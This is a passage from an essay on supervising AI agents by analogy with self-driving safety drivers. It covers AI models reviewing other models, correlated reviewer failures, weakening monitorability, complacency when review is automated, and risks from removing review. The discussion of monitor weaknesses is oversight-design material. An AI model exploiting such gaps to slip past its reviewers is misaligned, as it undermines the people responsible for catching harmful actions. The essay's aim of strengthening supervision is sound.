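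A company could also try to make the agent's and the reviewer's failures less alike by using a reviewer from another developer, or by giving the reviewer raw records instead of the agent's account. These precautions seem worthwhile, though models from different developers may still have learned from much of the same text. Companies now commonly use one AI model to monitor another, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AISI report, that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

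An automated reviewer may also make the person less careful, because a programmer who knows that another model has already checked a command has one more reason to approve it. Automatic emergency braking causes less of this problem when it seldom acts and the driver still has to drive, whereas an automated reviewer checks every action and visibly does the supervisor's job.

### Recheck the argument when a reviewer leaves or autonomy grows

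Uber removed the second operator from its cars without replacing the protection that person had provided. For agents, the lesson applies to any change that could affect how many harmful actions occur or how many of them someone catches, such as turning off approvals, giving the agent access to live customer data, or letting it run overnight. The lesson matters even more for agents than for cars because these changes are so easy to make that a programmer may not think of them as safety decisions.

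Some companies seem to be removing review without much thought. According to figures O'Reilly cites from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work, code changes merged without any human or AI review rose by 31.3%. The rate of production incidents per merged change was more than three times that of a comparison group with little AI use. These figures are a good reason to check whether skipping review causes incidents, but they don't show that it does, since companies that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways.

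Rechecking may support removing the reviewer. If the reviewer catches almost nothing that the automatic checks miss, removing them reduces safety only slightly and frees them to examine decisions where they could help. The company needs to know whether this is the case before it makes the change.

Brown (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable*, suggests that people are more useful as advisers than as passive backups. Brown contrasts Uber, which used its safety driver as a passive backup, with Waymo, whose remote staff advise a car when it encounters an ambiguous situation. Answering a specific question is easier than watching for a failure that may never come, and AI agents can ask such questions too. But Brown gives the remote staff too much credit for Waymo's safety record. A Waymo car has to brake for a pedestrian by itself, because no remote assistant could respond in time. The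 comparison also doesn't support Brown's conclusion that human oversight is an immutable requirement in safety-critical work, since Waymo achieved its record after removing the human supervisor from the car.

### Limit use to conditions a person can supervise

A sudden maneuver can leave even an attentive driver too little time to respond, so supervision is easier at lower speeds and on simpler roads. To apply this lesson to an agent, a company must specify in advance which conditions are too demanding for the supervisor, and then prevent the agent from operating in them.

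A car's limits are mostly physical, such as a list of streets or a maximum speed. Some limits on agents are just as clear, so this part of the lesson transfers well. For example, a company could let a billing agent issue refunds of up to $50 by itself, hold larger ones for an accountant, block it from deleting records and cap the accountant's workload at 40 requests a day.

Limits on the kind of task are much harder to define. Reid and colleagues note that self-driving cars are agents too, in the sense that they plan, act and observe the result in a loop, but that agents based on language models are general-purpose. Their abilities are uneven, and slightly rewording a request can affect how well they perform. For example, a rule that an agent may only fix bugs could cover both a spelling mistake and a subtle flaw in a payment system. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that developers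 can't list every possible sequence of actions in advance.

The limit may work better if it depends on what the supervisor can check. According to Reid and colleagues, software is unusually easy to check because tests expose many errors quickly, while legal work needs a qualified practitioner to assess it. A lawyer could therefore supervise an agent that drafts leases, but a shopkeeper who wanted a lease couldn't, even though the agent and the task are the same. The lesson from driving applies only partly to kinds of task, because a company has to judge the supervisor as well as the agent, and people aren't always good at judging what they can check.

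### The case against using driving as a precedent

An essay in Scientific American argues that language models and automated driving are fundamentally different. Driving puts passengers and everyone else on the road at risk, so its software must be far more dependable than a language model that supports a desktop or phone app. The essay warns against optimism about self-driving cars, but the difference it describes is also a reason to doubt that the lessons of driving apply to agents.

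A critic could go further and argue that most of an agent's mistakes waste an afternoon at worst. A supervisor who has time to think and can restore a backup may then be good enough, even with a high probability of missing errors. Much of the research on attention also tested people's ability to spot brief visual signals, such as a skip of Mackworth's pointer or a car in the fog. Reading a command and deciding whether it is safe is a different mental task. Copying the rules for safety drivers could therefore burden millions of ordinary users with training and tests, for a problem that researchers have mainly demonstrated in other settings.

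Much of this is right. Nobody should expect an agent's supervisor to lose concentration after the same amount of time as a radar observer, and the time a driver needs to brake is irrelevant to someone approving a command. The extra time and reversibility are also real advantages, and a company should get credit for them in its safety argument if it can show that its pauses and backups work.

But people may not use the time they have to think, as Anthropic's testers showed. The stakes can also be high. Mitchell and colleagues list unauthorized payments and the exposure of private data among the risks of agents. An agent with access to a hospital's systems could contribute to a patient's death. The Scientific American essay contrasts driving with models that manipulate words into sentences, but that description doesn't fit an agent that can move money.

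The technologies also have more in common than the essay suggests. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* explains that a language model guesses the next words from its training data, and that driving software interprets a scene by making similar guesses from labeled images. Both kinds of system fail in ways that are hard to predict, so a supervisor can't rely only on a memorized list of weaknesses.

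Users of agents, like safety drivers, can be blamed for failures they didn't cause alone, and this similarity doesn't depend on speed. Passi and Singh apply Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone to agents, and warn that users may become "liability sponges" who take the blame for failures that others helped cause. They argue that companies often rely on users to keep agents safe without giving them the authority or resources to supervise. A user who approved a disastrous command might have had even less control than the safety driver in Tempe. The driver could have prevented the crash by watching the road, but a user without the expertise to understand a command may read it carefully and still miss the danger.

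The critic is still right about much everyday use. Someone whose agent sorts vacation photos on a backed-up laptop, with no access to email or the internet, doesn't need to estimate a miss probability. The worst likely outcome is spending ten minutes restoring the photos from the backup, whether or not anyone was watching the agent.
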